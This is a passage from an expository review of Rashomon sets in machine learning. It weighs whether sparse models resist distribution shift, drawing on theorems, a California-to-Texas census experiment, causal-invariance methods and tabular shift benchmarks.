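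Many of the tabular data sets in the Rashomon literature have few features and many cases. The FICO credit data have 23 features and 10,459 cases, so by the same formula, estimating a coefficient for every feature adds only about 0.2% of the noise variance to the prediction error. A sparse linear model should therefore at best roughly match the accuracy of the full one on these data. Deep trees and neural networks come from much larger model classes, so limiting their size can reduce overfitting even here, though averaging many models can too.

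## Why depending on few features can protect against distribution shift

The counting bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data, so they cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on that source and disagree everywhere else. Suppose every photograph in a training set of cats and dogs has a red pixel in the same corner. One rule identifies the animal from the rest of the picture. Another gives the same answer as the first when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is not. The two rules are equally accurate on photographs with the red pixel, but on all others the second is wrong wherever the first is right.

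Aaronson and colleagues connect such cases to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the emeralds they dig up after that date to be green. Aaronson and colleagues explain this preference by counting features. "Grue" depends on the date as well as colour, so it uses one more feature than "green", just as the second photograph rule uses one more pixel than the first.

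The number of features a rule uses depends on which features are basic. If a language had basic words for "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it), its speakers would need the date to define "green". *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) generalises this objection, arguing that no form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, can justify induction, because simplicity is "fundamentally contingent upon one's perspective and prior beliefs". Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes already divided into features, such as sights and sounds. In tabular data, the table's designer makes that division. A rule that rejects borrowers whose debts exceed 40% of their income uses two features if the table lists debt and income, but one if it lists their ratio.

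### The theorem and its proof

In an earlier essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson called the counting argument close to a mathematical justification for Occam's razor, but noted that it needs an assumption about the distribution of observations. The new theorem allows that distribution to change, as long as the change does not affect certain features.

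Let f be the true rule, which for now determines every label without noise, and h a rule that a learner has found. Both are k-sparse, so each depends on at most k of the n features. Let A contain every feature that f or h uses, which is at most 2k features. Let η be the error rate we are willing to accept, and d the VC dimension of the rules available on any k given features. The theorem requires a number of training cases m of at least

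C × (d + k log n)/η × log(1/δη),

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training cases also agrees with f on at least a share 1 − η of the test cases. This holds for every test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way.

Whether h and f agree on a case depends only on the features in A. Those features have the same joint distribution in the training source and the test source, so h and f disagree equally often in both. The standard theorem for new cases from the training source limits their disagreement to at most a share η of those cases, so the same limit applies to the test cases.

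The learner does not need to know which features the true function f uses, but the features used by the learned rule h must be stable too. Suppose f(x) = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1, and a second feature x₂ is 0 in every training case. The rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" (XOR) gets every training case right. If x₂ is 1 in every test case, XOR is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed. Two rules that fit the same training data can therefore be protected against different shifts.

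Here, preferring fewer features leads to the right rule, because x₁ alone also fits the data. This preference does not help if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case, because the rules "x₁" and "x₂" then fit equally well and use one feature each. If the two features always differ in the test cases, the rule "x₂" is always wrong. Each feature may still be 1 in half the test cases, as in training, which is why the theorem refers to their joint distribution.

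A spurious feature can even give the sparser rule. In the hospital that X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a rule based on the type of machine needs only one feature, while a rule based on the image needs many pixels. If both fitted the training data, anyone who preferred fewer features would choose the machine rule. The theorem would still be true, but its guarantee would not cover a hospital that assigns its machines differently.

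### Partial overlap and noisy outcomes

Aaronson and colleagues next relax the requirement that the features in A keep exactly the same distribution. The weaker condition applies to every group of cases that can be defined by those features and makes up at least a share η of the test data. Each such group's share of the training data must be at least r times its share of the test data. If students are 5% of a bank's past applicants and 20% of its new ones, and the rule uses student status, then r is at most 0.25. A rule that is wrong on a share η of the test cases must then be wrong on at least a share rη of the training cases, so the learner needs enough data to detect this smaller error. At r = 0.25, that takes slightly more than four times as many cases. If a group that makes up at least a share η of the test data is missing from the training data, r is zero and there is no guarantee.

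Adding a feature to A can lower r but never raise it, because it defines more groups whose shares may have changed. A rule with fewer features is safer in this sense.

For noisy labels, the theorem limits the test error of the k-sparse rule with the lowest training error to

(opt + λ)/r + η.

Here opt is the lowest error of any k-sparse rule on the training source. The term λ is the lowest sum of training and test error of any single k-sparse rule, so it is small only if one rule has low error on both. The number of training cases the theorem requires now grows with 1/(r²η²). If there is no noise and the same true rule holds for both training and test, opt and λ are zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier result.

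This bound is too weak to be useful for most of the noisy tables in the Rashomon literature. If the best sparse rule is wrong on 27% of loans both before and after the shift, opt is 0.27 and λ is 0.54. Even with perfect overlap, the bound allows an error of 81%, which is worse than guessing. If the rule is wrong on 13% of loans before and after the shift, the bound is 39%, and it doubles if r is one half.

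A model's error rate depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome and the features the model uses, so a shift that leaves this distribution unchanged does not affect the error rate. When a model uses fewer features, there are fewer ways for a shift to change this distribution. But leaving out a feature is not always safe. Suppose a loan model does not use employment status, and many borrowers lose their jobs. Borrowers with the same record now default more often, but the model's predictions for them stay the same, so its accuracy changes.

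### Fewer features to keep stable

The theorem's advantage for sparse rules comes mainly from the stability condition and much less from the number of training cases. Consider linear rules on 711 columns, as in the experiment that Aaronson and colleagues ran. Their formula for the VC dimension of rules that use ten of the columns gives

4 × 11 + 10 × 10 × ln 711 ≈ 701,

compared with 712 for linear rules on all the columns. By this formula, the two classes need almost the same amount of data. The sparse rule, however, needs stability in at most 20 columns if the truth is equally sparse, while a rule that uses all 711 needs it in every one.

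The near-tie in sample size comes partly from loose constants. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017) prove in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* that the VC dimension of k-sparse linear rules on n columns lies between k log₂(2n/k) and 2k log₂(en/k). For rules using ten of 711 columns, the dimension is between 72 and 152, so sparsity does save data. The saving is smaller for rules using about 100 columns, because the lower bound is already close to 390.

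Aaronson and colleagues also try to make the argument depend less on how the table splits information into features. They define a "subspace junta" as a rule of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W combines the n features into k weighted sums and g uses only those sums. If an outcome depends on a borrower's total debt, and the table lists 20 debts separately, the rule needs 20 features but only one sum. The theorem then requires stability only in the sums that the learned rule and the true rule use.

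Learning which sums to use takes more data than learning which features to use, because the VC dimension grows in proportion to n rather than log n. The function g must also be restricted. If g switches between 0 and 1 at every whole number, the learner can choose weights that label any number of cases in any way, so the VC dimension is infinite even for this one g. Aaronson and colleagues therefore restrict g to combinations of a fixed number of polynomial inequalities.

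This version no longer favours sparse linear models, because every linear classifier depends on a single weighted sum, whether it has ten non-zero coefficients or 700. This version also doesn't remove Goodman's difficulty, since "grue" is not a weighted sum of colour and date.

### From California to Texas

To see whether sparsity helps in practice, Aaronson and colleagues predicted whether working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 2024 census survey data from California and tested on Texas. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. The model was logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They tried 17 penalty strengths on five random splits of the Californian data, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy. These are eight of the 17 results:

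| Non-zero coefficients (average) | Penalty (weakest = 1) | California, validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500,000 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 64,000 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 19,000 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 3,500 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 1,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 200 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701 | 20 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 702 | 1 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

All the models with 102 or more coefficients are within 0.2 points of one another in California, so they belong to the same Rashomon set (in the validation version) even at a very small tolerance. In Texas, they differ by up to 9.5 points. Validation in California shows almost none of this difference. Ordinary overfitting is not the cause, because the densest model's accuracy was only about half a point lower on the validation data than on the training data.

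The results do not support making models as sparse as possible. Accuracy in Texas rises by five points as the number of coefficients increases from eight to 102. From eight to 164 coefficients, the drop in accuracy from California to Texas stays between 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the sparsest models lose about as much accuracy as moderately sparse ones.

The benefit of choosing the sparsest good model depends on the tolerance. An analyst who picks the model with the highest validation accuracy gets one with 449 coefficients, which scores 86.2% in Texas. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, the sparsest model has 102 coefficients and scores 86.8%. With a tolerance of one point, it has 52 and scores 86.1%, which is no improvement on ordinary validation. In this experiment, sparse models have a large advantage only over models with almost no penalty, which few analysts would use with 711 columns.

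### What else changed along with the count

The number of coefficients cannot explain the whole decline in Texas. The decline is 1.4 points between 102 and 604 coefficients, but 8.1 points between 604 and 702. The last 30 coefficients account for 5.6 of those 8.1 points, and the final step, which adds about one coefficient on average, accounts for 1.7. As those last 30 are added, the penalty becomes 200 times weaker, so the coefficients already in the model can grow. Having small weights is a different kind of simplicity from having few features, and the sparsity theorem does not cover it. One could separate the two effects by refitting the 102 selected columns without a penalty, or by shrinking the coefficients of all 711 columns without removing any, but the experiment includes neither comparison.

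The choice of columns may matter even more. Aaronson and colleagues combined the features of five prediction tasks from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). Only 287 of the resulting 711 columns come from the features that Ding and colleagues chose for predicting income. The others include codes for a person's state, home area and workplace area. Each of these areas lies within a single state, according to the Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Areas (PUMAs)*, so a coefficient for an area of California has no meaning in Texas.

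Aaronson and colleagues gave each category its own yes-or-no column, dropped Texas-only categories, and filled the columns for California-only categories with zeros in the Texas data. If they treated the state code this way, its column is 1 for every Californian and 0 for every Texan, making it almost literally a red pixel. The area codes can cause a similar problem. Every Californian has a 1 in exactly one home-area column, so adding the same amount to all the area coefficients has the same effect as raising the model's baseline by that amount. If the penalty is weak, the data hardly determine how much of the baseline ends up in these columns, and most or all of that part disappears in Texas.

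This would explain why Texas accuracy keeps falling while California accuracy stays the same. It also fits the variation between the five splits. The standard deviation of Texas accuracy is below 0.1 points for every model with up to 536 coefficients, and between about 0.5 and 1 point for the three densest. The paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, an analyst who knows what the columns mean could avoid much of the decline by deleting the location columns, without using a sparse model.

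Aaronson and colleagues measured how far each column's distribution differs between the states. For a yes-or-no column, this is the difference between the shares of people with a 1. The largest difference among the columns a model uses rises sharply at around 100 coefficients, about where accuracy in Texas peaks. But they looked at columns one at a time, and the theorem concerns joint distributions. They also do not know which features truly determine income, so they claim only an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas.

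The experiment also covers only one pair of states. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on one state and tested them on the others, and they found the results unpredictable.

### Causes instead of few features

A causal argument gives a different reason for leaving features out. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the relation between an outcome and all its direct causes survives changes to the other variables. They write the outcome in environment e, such as a hospital or a year, as

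Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, noise),

where S is the set of direct causes, and both g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. The type of X-ray machine is an effect of how sick the patient is. A hospital with different habits changes the relation between machine and illness, but not the relation between illness and its causes.

This is stronger than the sparsity theorem in that the causes can have any distribution in the new environment, although a learner still needs training cases in the relevant range to learn g. But it assumes that the change does not act directly on the outcome and that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. A recession can violate the first assumption if the borrowers' records omit something it changed, such as employment.

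The argument favours using the right features, which may not be few. An example from Peters and colleagues, given for another purpose, shows that using only some of the direct causes can be worse than using all of them. The outcome is the sum of two causes, X₂ and X₃, plus noise, and X₃ tends to fall by one whenever X₂ rises by one. In the original data, the two effects cancel, so a model that uses only X₂ gives it a coefficient of zero. If someone then fixes X₃ at zero, each unit of X₂ raises the outcome by one. The sparser model still predicts no effect, while the model with both causes remains correct.

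To find the causes, Peters and colleagues test whether each subset of the features has the same relation to the outcome in all environments, then keep the features that appear in every subset that passes. With high probability, all the features that remain are causes. With data from only one environment, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method selects nothing. It therefore could not identify the causes of income from the Californian data alone. A short list from this method also doesn't show that the outcome has few causes, because the environments may have been too similar to reveal the others.

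Features that are not causes can also be stable. The income experiment, for example, includes a person's income-to-poverty ratio, which is a consequence of income. It should still predict income in Texas because the link is largely arithmetic. Restricting a model to causes can therefore remove useful, stable predictors, and only tests on real data can show whether the gain in stability is worth losing them.

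### Penalties stronger than cross-validation suggests

Hidden common causes violate the second assumption, but a penalty may reduce the resulting error. Suppose cautious people are more likely to have savings accounts and less likely to default. If the table does not record caution, a regression will overestimate how much having a savings account lowers the risk of default. It will then underestimate the risk for borrowers who have accounts only because a new government scheme opened them. Cross-validation cannot detect this error, because the same hidden cause affects the validation data.

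*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) showed that the error from hidden causes can behave like overfitting. In its model, many independent hidden sources affect both the inputs and the outcome through randomly chosen weights. The resulting error in the regression coefficients has the same distribution as the error from a small sample, with the number of hidden sources in place of the number of cases. A ridge or lasso penalty reduces both errors, so it remains useful even with unlimited data.

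To set the penalty, he estimated the strength of the hidden causes from the pattern of the regression coefficients. He tested this on simulated data with 30 features and 1,000 cases. A trial was a success if the coefficients were clearly closer to the true effects than both the unpenalised coefficients and a vector of zeros:

| Method | Ridge: successes | Lasso: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Janzing's penalty | 69% | 55% |
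| Cross-validation | 8% | 15% |

Cross-validation gave penalties that were too weak, as he expected. He created a hidden cause in real data on red wine by removing alcohol from the list of ingredients. The relative error of the coefficients was about 0.8 with cross-validation, 0.45 with his ridge penalty and 0.35 with his lasso penalty.

These results support shrinking coefficients, but they do not show that setting some to zero adds any benefit. Ridge regression, which removes no features, did better than the lasso in the simulation and worse on the wine data. Janzing also proved a bound on how much a model's error can grow when someone sets the inputs from outside. The bound depends on the number of dimensions that the model class spans. Linear models that may use any ten features together span the same space as linear models that use every feature, so the bound is no tighter for the sparse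 models unless the analyst fixes the ten in advance. Janzing asks readers not to repeat the claim about penalties without stating its strong assumptions.

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out when the advice holds for ridge regression with many features. If the hidden causes are unrelated to the true effects, the best causal penalty is always stronger than the best predictive one, as Janzing had conjectured. But hidden causes can also mask an effect, and then the best causal penalty is weaker than the predictive one. For example, if a feature's true effect is 2 and the regression gives 1, shrinking the coefficient moves it further from the true value. You cannot tell from a single source of data which case applies, because models with and without hidden causes can produce the same observations.

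## What a distribution shift does to the set of good models

A distribution shift can raise error much more for some models in a Rashomon set than for others. If the shift is tiny, every good model, sparse or dense, still has an error close to that of the best one. After a large shift, models that tied on the training source can have very different errors, and an analyst usually needs data from another place or period to find out which of them still work.

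### Small shifts

Hsu and colleagues prove a guarantee for small shifts (their Theorem 5.4). It concerns the true Rashomon set, which uses expected loss over the population. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old distribution D to the new one D′. This is the average, over cases drawn from D, of the logarithm of how much likelier the case is under D than under D′. It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if some of the old cases can no longer occur. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the shift is a covariate shift, and

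KL(D‖D′) ≤ ε²/8.

Then every model within ε/2 of the best before the shift is within ε of the best after it.

The proof uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same event.

1. If losses lie between 0 and 1, no model's expected loss can rise or fall by more than TV.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), which here is at most √(ε²/16) = ε/4.
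3. The shift can therefore raise one model's loss by ε/4 and lower a competitor's by ε/4, so a gap between them grows by at most ε/2. A gap that was at most ε/2 is now at most ε.

For a tolerance of five percentage points, the allowed divergence, ε²/8, is about 0.0003. A single yes-or-no feature reaches this limit when its share rises from 50% of cases to 51.25%. A random sample of 1,600 people from an unchanged population would differ from 50% by at least that much about a third of the time. If ten independent features all shift equally from 50%, each can reach only about 50.4%. For the bank whose share of students rises from 5% to 20%, the divergence is at least 0.094, or 300 times the limit. Between California and Texas, the divergence is infinite if the data include a column that records the state.

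The proof does not depend on the kind of model, so the theorem applies to a network with a million weights as well as to a seven-leaf tree and gives sparse models no advantage. The proof does not use the covariate-shift condition either, so the theorem also covers equally small concept shifts.

The theorem is about the gap between a model's error and the best model's, not how accurate the model is. Hsu and colleagues point out that a shift can make the task harder for every model at once. When the shift is within the allowance, step 1 shows that each model's error changes by at most 1.25 points (for ε = 0.05). After a larger shift, a model's error can double and the model can still stay in the set, provided the other models do as badly.

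For least-squares regression, Hsu and colleagues have a separate result on concept shifts. The old and new distributions each have their own best coefficients, and the point halfway between the two belongs to both Rashomon sets if

TV ≤ 2√(ε σ) / ((b − a)C).

Here the outcomes lie between a and b, C is the greatest length of an input vector, and σ measures the spread of the inputs in the direction where they vary least. With p features, σ is at most C²/p. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.01 in squared error, the condition therefore allows a TV of at most 0.063 with ten features and 0.02 with 100. Having fewer features helps, but the result only shows that some model is good both before and after the shift, and locating the halfway point requires data from the new distribution.

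### Changing a few training cases

Hsu and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.5) that if two training sets of n cases differ in at most K cases, every model in the first training set's Rashomon set with tolerance ε is also in the second's with tolerance ε + 2K/n. Changing K cases moves a model's error rate by at most K/n, and two models can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by up to 2K/n. If 100 of 10,000 loans change, widening the tolerance by two percentage points is enough to keep every model.

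They tested this on four data sets with TreeFARMS, the algorithm that lists every good sparse tree, at a tolerance of three points. To change K cases, they deleted K from one cluster of similar cases, duplicated K from another, and flipped each duplicate's label with probability one half. They then counted how many of the original trees remained in the set.

According to the main text, more than 80% of the trees remained in the set even when 6% of the cases had changed. The figure is given there for the widened tolerance, but according to the appendix every tree remained at that tolerance, as the theorem requires. The 80% therefore presumably refers to the fixed tolerance of three points, which is the more informative test because the widened tolerance is 15 points when 6% of the cases have changed. The count does not measure how accurate the trees were on the changed data or how many new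 trees joined the set.

Xin and colleagues prove that when K of n cases are removed, the best tree for the remaining data is already on the list of good trees for the full data, provided the list's relative tolerance is at least 2K/(n × best score). With a best score of 0.30 and 1% of the cases removed, a tolerance of 6.7% is enough, so an analyst can find the new best tree by rescoring the old list.

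They removed 1% of cases with a particular characteristic, such as having eaten at expensive restaurants at least four times, and compared every tree's score before and after. They report a high correlation between the two scores but give no coefficient, and the best tree sometimes changed. They conclude that near-optimal sparse trees are robust to a shift in the sample. The test is too mild to support much of that conclusion, because the restaurant data cover 1,417 people, and removing at most 14 of them can change a tree's error rate by no more than one percentage point. They also did not run the test on dense models.

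### Ties that break after a large shift

An error rate is an average over different kinds of cases, and a shift changes the weights in that average. Suppose two loan models both have error rates one percentage point higher than the best model's. The first is one point worse for every group of applicants. The second is 20 points worse for students, who are 5% of applicants, and equally good for everyone else. If students become 20% of applicants, the first model is still one point worse than the best model, but the second is now four points worse.

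A model that makes the best possible prediction for every kind of applicant stays the best under any covariate shift. A small tree is less likely to predict this well for every kind, because it has to treat many different applicants alike. With enough data, a more flexible model therefore has an advantage under this kind of shift.

The training data and the test score do not determine which of many models the algorithm will return, a general problem that researchers call underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described it in 2020. They found, according to Zuin and Veloso's *A 6 or a 9?*, that repeating a training run with a different random seed can produce models that have identical test performance but behave very differently in use. Such differences appear only in stress tests, which use data chosen to differ from the training source.

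Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example in which the tie is exact. In their simulation, a taxi has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They computed the best way to complete five jobs and trained 100 small neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed. With a program that works out every situation a network can get into and how likely it is, they found that 82 of the 100 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Many of these networks nevertheless ranked the ten inputs differently in importance. Gross and colleagues then gave five of them longer tasks. The table shows the probability of completing every job:

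| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Average | 100% | 88% | 42% | 5% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Neither more validation on the five-job task nor a tighter tolerance could have separated these networks. One of the ten inputs is the number of jobs done, which in the longer tasks takes values it never took in training. A network that ignored this input could not react to the new values, so using fewer inputs might have helped, but Gross and colleagues did not try leaving this one out.

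### Choosing with data from elsewhere

An analyst can build the set with data from the training source and use data from other sources to choose from it. A group of hospitals, for example, could list every small tree within one point of the best at its main site, then score those trees on patients from other sites, later years and separate age groups. It could drop any tree that does badly on one of these. The worst result matters more than the average, because a good average can hide a failure like the one with the students.

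If several trees remain, sparsity is a reasonable tie-breaker, since a tree that uses fewer features has fewer that can shift. A doctor can also read a short tree and judge whether each feature will mean the same thing at the next hospital.

Zuin and Veloso describe experts using their knowledge this way. Working with the steelmaker Aperam, Zuin and Veloso sampled about a million models that predict surface defects and kept the 6% that beat a model using all the variables. Metallurgists rejected patterns that made no practical sense, such as raising the carbon content so far that the plates would no longer count as duplex steel. The plant turned the most relevant remaining patterns into production rules for 2019 and 2020, and one type of defect fell from 49% to 3%. Other changes at the plant may have contributed.

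Scoring thousands of trees on a small shifted sample again risks choosing one that did well by luck. With 1,000 patients from a new hospital and 100,000 trees, the counting bound allows the chosen tree's measured error to be off by up to 8.7 percentage points. A shortlist of 100 trees, drawn up before anyone looks at the new data, reduces this to 6.4 points. A good result at one new hospital is also weak evidence about the next, so it helps to hold out at least one site from the selection for a final check.

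The set may also contain no model that stays accurate after the shift. Suppose knowing the type of machine raises accuracy from 80% to 90% in the hospital with the portable X-ray machine. With a tolerance of two points, every model in the set uses the machine type, and a stress test can only find the least bad of them. The analyst has to remove that feature and compute a new set. Hsu and colleagues suggest that after a shift it is enough to look for a good model within the existing set, but their theorem supports this only for very small shifts.

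None of these studies measures how much selection by stress test gains over ordinary validation on real tables.

### When there are no shifted data

Analysts often have to choose a model before labelled data from after the shift are available, as with the two-year loans in Hand's example. But the bank does have the new applications, and it can use them to see how much the choice of model could matter. On any set of cases, the error rates of two models differ by at most the share of cases on which the models disagree. Hsu and colleagues use this inequality to study deliberate attacks on single models, but it holds for every kind of shift. If two models disagree on 2% of the new applicants, their error rates on those applicants as a whole differ by at most two percentage points.

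Zuin and Veloso treat disagreement between good models as a warning that the new data differ from the training data. Agreement is less informative than they suggest, because models can agree and all be wrong. If a recession doesn't show up in the records, every model may go on approving the same borrowers, many of whom now default.

If there are no new inputs either, the analyst can split the existing data by place or year. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) did this in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, with models that infer causes of death from interviews with relatives. They used records from India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania, and kept those from one city, Dar es Salaam, for testing. But the data had too many features for them to compute a Rashomon set. Such a split also prepares an analyst only for shifts that resemble the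 differences already in the data.

If the data come from one hospital and one period, we can only choose between tied models by judgement. Preferring the sparsest is a guess about which features will stay stable. That guess fails in the X-ray machine case, and choosing the sparsest model with a one-point tolerance brought no gain in the California-to-Texas experiment.

### Voting instead of choosing

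An analyst who cannot tell which model will keep working after the shift can take a majority vote of several models. In the taxi simulation, the majority vote completed seven jobs every time, while a network picked at random from the five would have succeeded 42% of the time. At eight jobs, the vote always failed, although one of the networks succeeded 23% of the time.

Gross and colleagues also tried allowing any action that at least one of the five networks chose. Some sequence of these actions completed all the jobs every time, even in the ten-job task. To find it, they needed a program with an exact model of the taxi's environment, and a lender or a hospital does not have an exact model of its own environment.

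How much a vote helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Hsu and colleagues prove a bound for the case where each model is wrong on at most a share p of the altered cases, with p below one half, and the correlation between any two models' errors is at most ρ. As the number of models grows, the bound on the vote's error approaches

p(1 − p)ρ / [p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²].

If p is 30% and the errors are uncorrelated, the bound is zero. With a correlation of only 0.1, it rises to 34%, which is higher than each model's own error rate of 30%. Good models share many of their mistakes on noisy tabular data, because none of them can predict which borrower will lose a job. The bound therefore guarantees little on the kind of data where Rashomon sets tend to be large.

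To build ensembles whose members differ, Zuin and Veloso trained 100,000 decision trees on random subsets of the features and kept those that did about as well as a reference model. They then grouped the trees by the features that drove their predictions and combined representatives from each group. A shift that affects only a few features should make the predictions of only some trees worse.

They compared the ensembles with eight other methods, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On new data from the same source as the training data, their ensemble clearly beat the best other method on only one of nine data sets, on truck failures (0.911 against 0.888). On two others, fewer than 0.5% of the sampled trees qualified as good, and the ensemble did much worse than the best other method, scoring 0.632 against 0.801 on speed-dating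 data, for example.

They imitated a shift by adding random noise to the features of five data sets or shuffling the features' values. They report that their ensemble did best in most of these tests. But none of the five data sets had few good trees, and the method had already used the same kind of noise to choose ensemble members. Real shifts, such as a new population of patients, may be very different from random noise.

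Edelhertz and colleagues compared voting among good trees with subbagging, which trains many models on random parts of the data and averages their predictions. They measured instability, the share of retrainings on altered data that change the prediction for a given case. On the FICO credit data, the Rashomon set contained 5,497 trees but only 347 distinct patterns of predictions, so they grouped similar patterns before taking the vote. When they left out some training cases, voting and subbagging each reduced average instability from 0.041 to 0.005.

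Edelhertz and colleagues also made an artificial data set with few cases near the boundary between the classes, so that many different trees would fit it equally well. On this data set, the vote reduced average instability from 0.275 to 0.080, while subbagging reduced it to 0.033. The vote did better on the least stable case, reducing instability from 0.96 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 for subbagging. Neither method usually helped much on other data sets, and they do not recommend the vote as a general substitute for subbagging. Low instability also does not guarantee accuracy after a shift, and using a vote among 50 trees removes much of the reason for using small trees.

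## Measurements on real tabular data that shift

Since 2022, several groups have trained many kinds of model on one population and tested them on another. Most compared boosted trees with neural networks and methods designed for robustness, and left out sparse models. Their results still matter for the fourth claim because they show how closely accuracy after a shift follows accuracy before it.

### In-distribution accuracy as a guide

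Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, health care and politics. In each task, the final test cases come from a different population than the training data. For example, a model of voter turnout is trained on other regions of the United States and tested on the South. They tried 100 settings for each of 19 methods and kept each method's most accurate setting on validation data from the training population.

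Methods with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 over all tasks and methods. Out of distribution, the best boosted trees lost between 1.3 percentage points of accuracy (predicting income in a new region) and 34.5 (predicting whether pupils at new schools answer their next question correctly). The four tasks with losses of more than 11 points were also the four in which the outcome's frequency changed most. In-distribution accuracy and this change in frequency together explain 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

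Part of the correlation comes from differences between tasks, since an easy task tends to be easy for every method in both populations. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for comparing two models on the same task. But if it also holds within a task, a sparse model that is less accurate than the other model on the training source will usually be less accurate after the shift too.

None of the methods designed for robustness consistently beat boosted trees on the shifted data either. Some lost less accuracy than boosted trees, but mainly because they were less accurate before the shift. *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (Gardner et al., 2022) had already found that ordinary tree ensembles were as robust across demographic subgroups as specialised methods. Tree ensembles are standard tools, but they can contain hundreds of trees, so this result does not support sparse models.

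### When the relation of outcome to inputs changes

Subgroup tests may also be too easy. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined five common subgroup tests. A model trained on the largest group, such as white men, did almost as well on the smallest group as one trained on that smallest group. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore built WhyShift, a benchmark of larger shifts in census and traffic data.

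They tested 22 methods with 200 settings each and fitted a straight line to the accuracies before and after each shift. To separate covariate shift from concept shift, they compared a model's errors on the kinds of cases that both populations contain. If the model does worse on these in the new population, the relation between inputs and outcome must have changed. The table shows the loss for boosted trees and how well the line fitted all the methods. R² is 1 if the line predicts accuracy after the shift exactly from accuracy before it, and 0 if accuracy before the shift doesn't help the line predict accuracy after it.

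| Prediction task | Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
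| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

The line fits well in the two cases where mainly the inputs changed, and poorly in the other six. Concept shift is also the more common cause of large losses. Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift accounted for over half the loss in 87% (the paper's introduction says 80%). Liu and colleagues suspect that tabular datasets often lack features that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions.

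Where the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fails, a model's advantage in California may shrink to very little in Puerto Rico. A sparse model with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy could then come out ahead, but it could just as easily fall further behind. The methods tested included logistic regression, and their ranking changed from one shift to the next without consistently favouring it.

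In one case, adding a feature closed most of the accuracy gap between two populations. Boosted trees that predicted income were right in 81.7% of cases in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues looked for the kinds of people for whom models of the two populations differed most, then added a census question about how well a person speaks English. Accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, at 81.8%. The models with and without the feature would belong to the same Rashomon set at almost any tolerance, yet the one with more features did eight points better after the shift. However, the researchers used data from Puerto Rico to choose the feature, and they present the case as an illustration. An analyst with only Californian data would have seen a gain of 0.1 points and might have dropped the feature to keep the model sparse.

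### Using only the causes

According to the causal argument, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should generalise better to a new population. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, most from TableShift. They used published research to sort each task's features by whether they cause the outcome. Of 25 features in the diabetes task, they classed four as clearly causal (education, past smoking, sex and marital status). They classed another 13, such as obesity and diet, as only arguably causal because diabetes may also affect them. They put high blood pressure in neither group because it is more likely a consequence of diabetes.

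They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on the causal features alone, on the causal and arguably causal features together, and on all features. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features had the best accuracy before and after the shift, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of the causal models. The causal models had the smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, and they achieved it by predicting the more common outcome.

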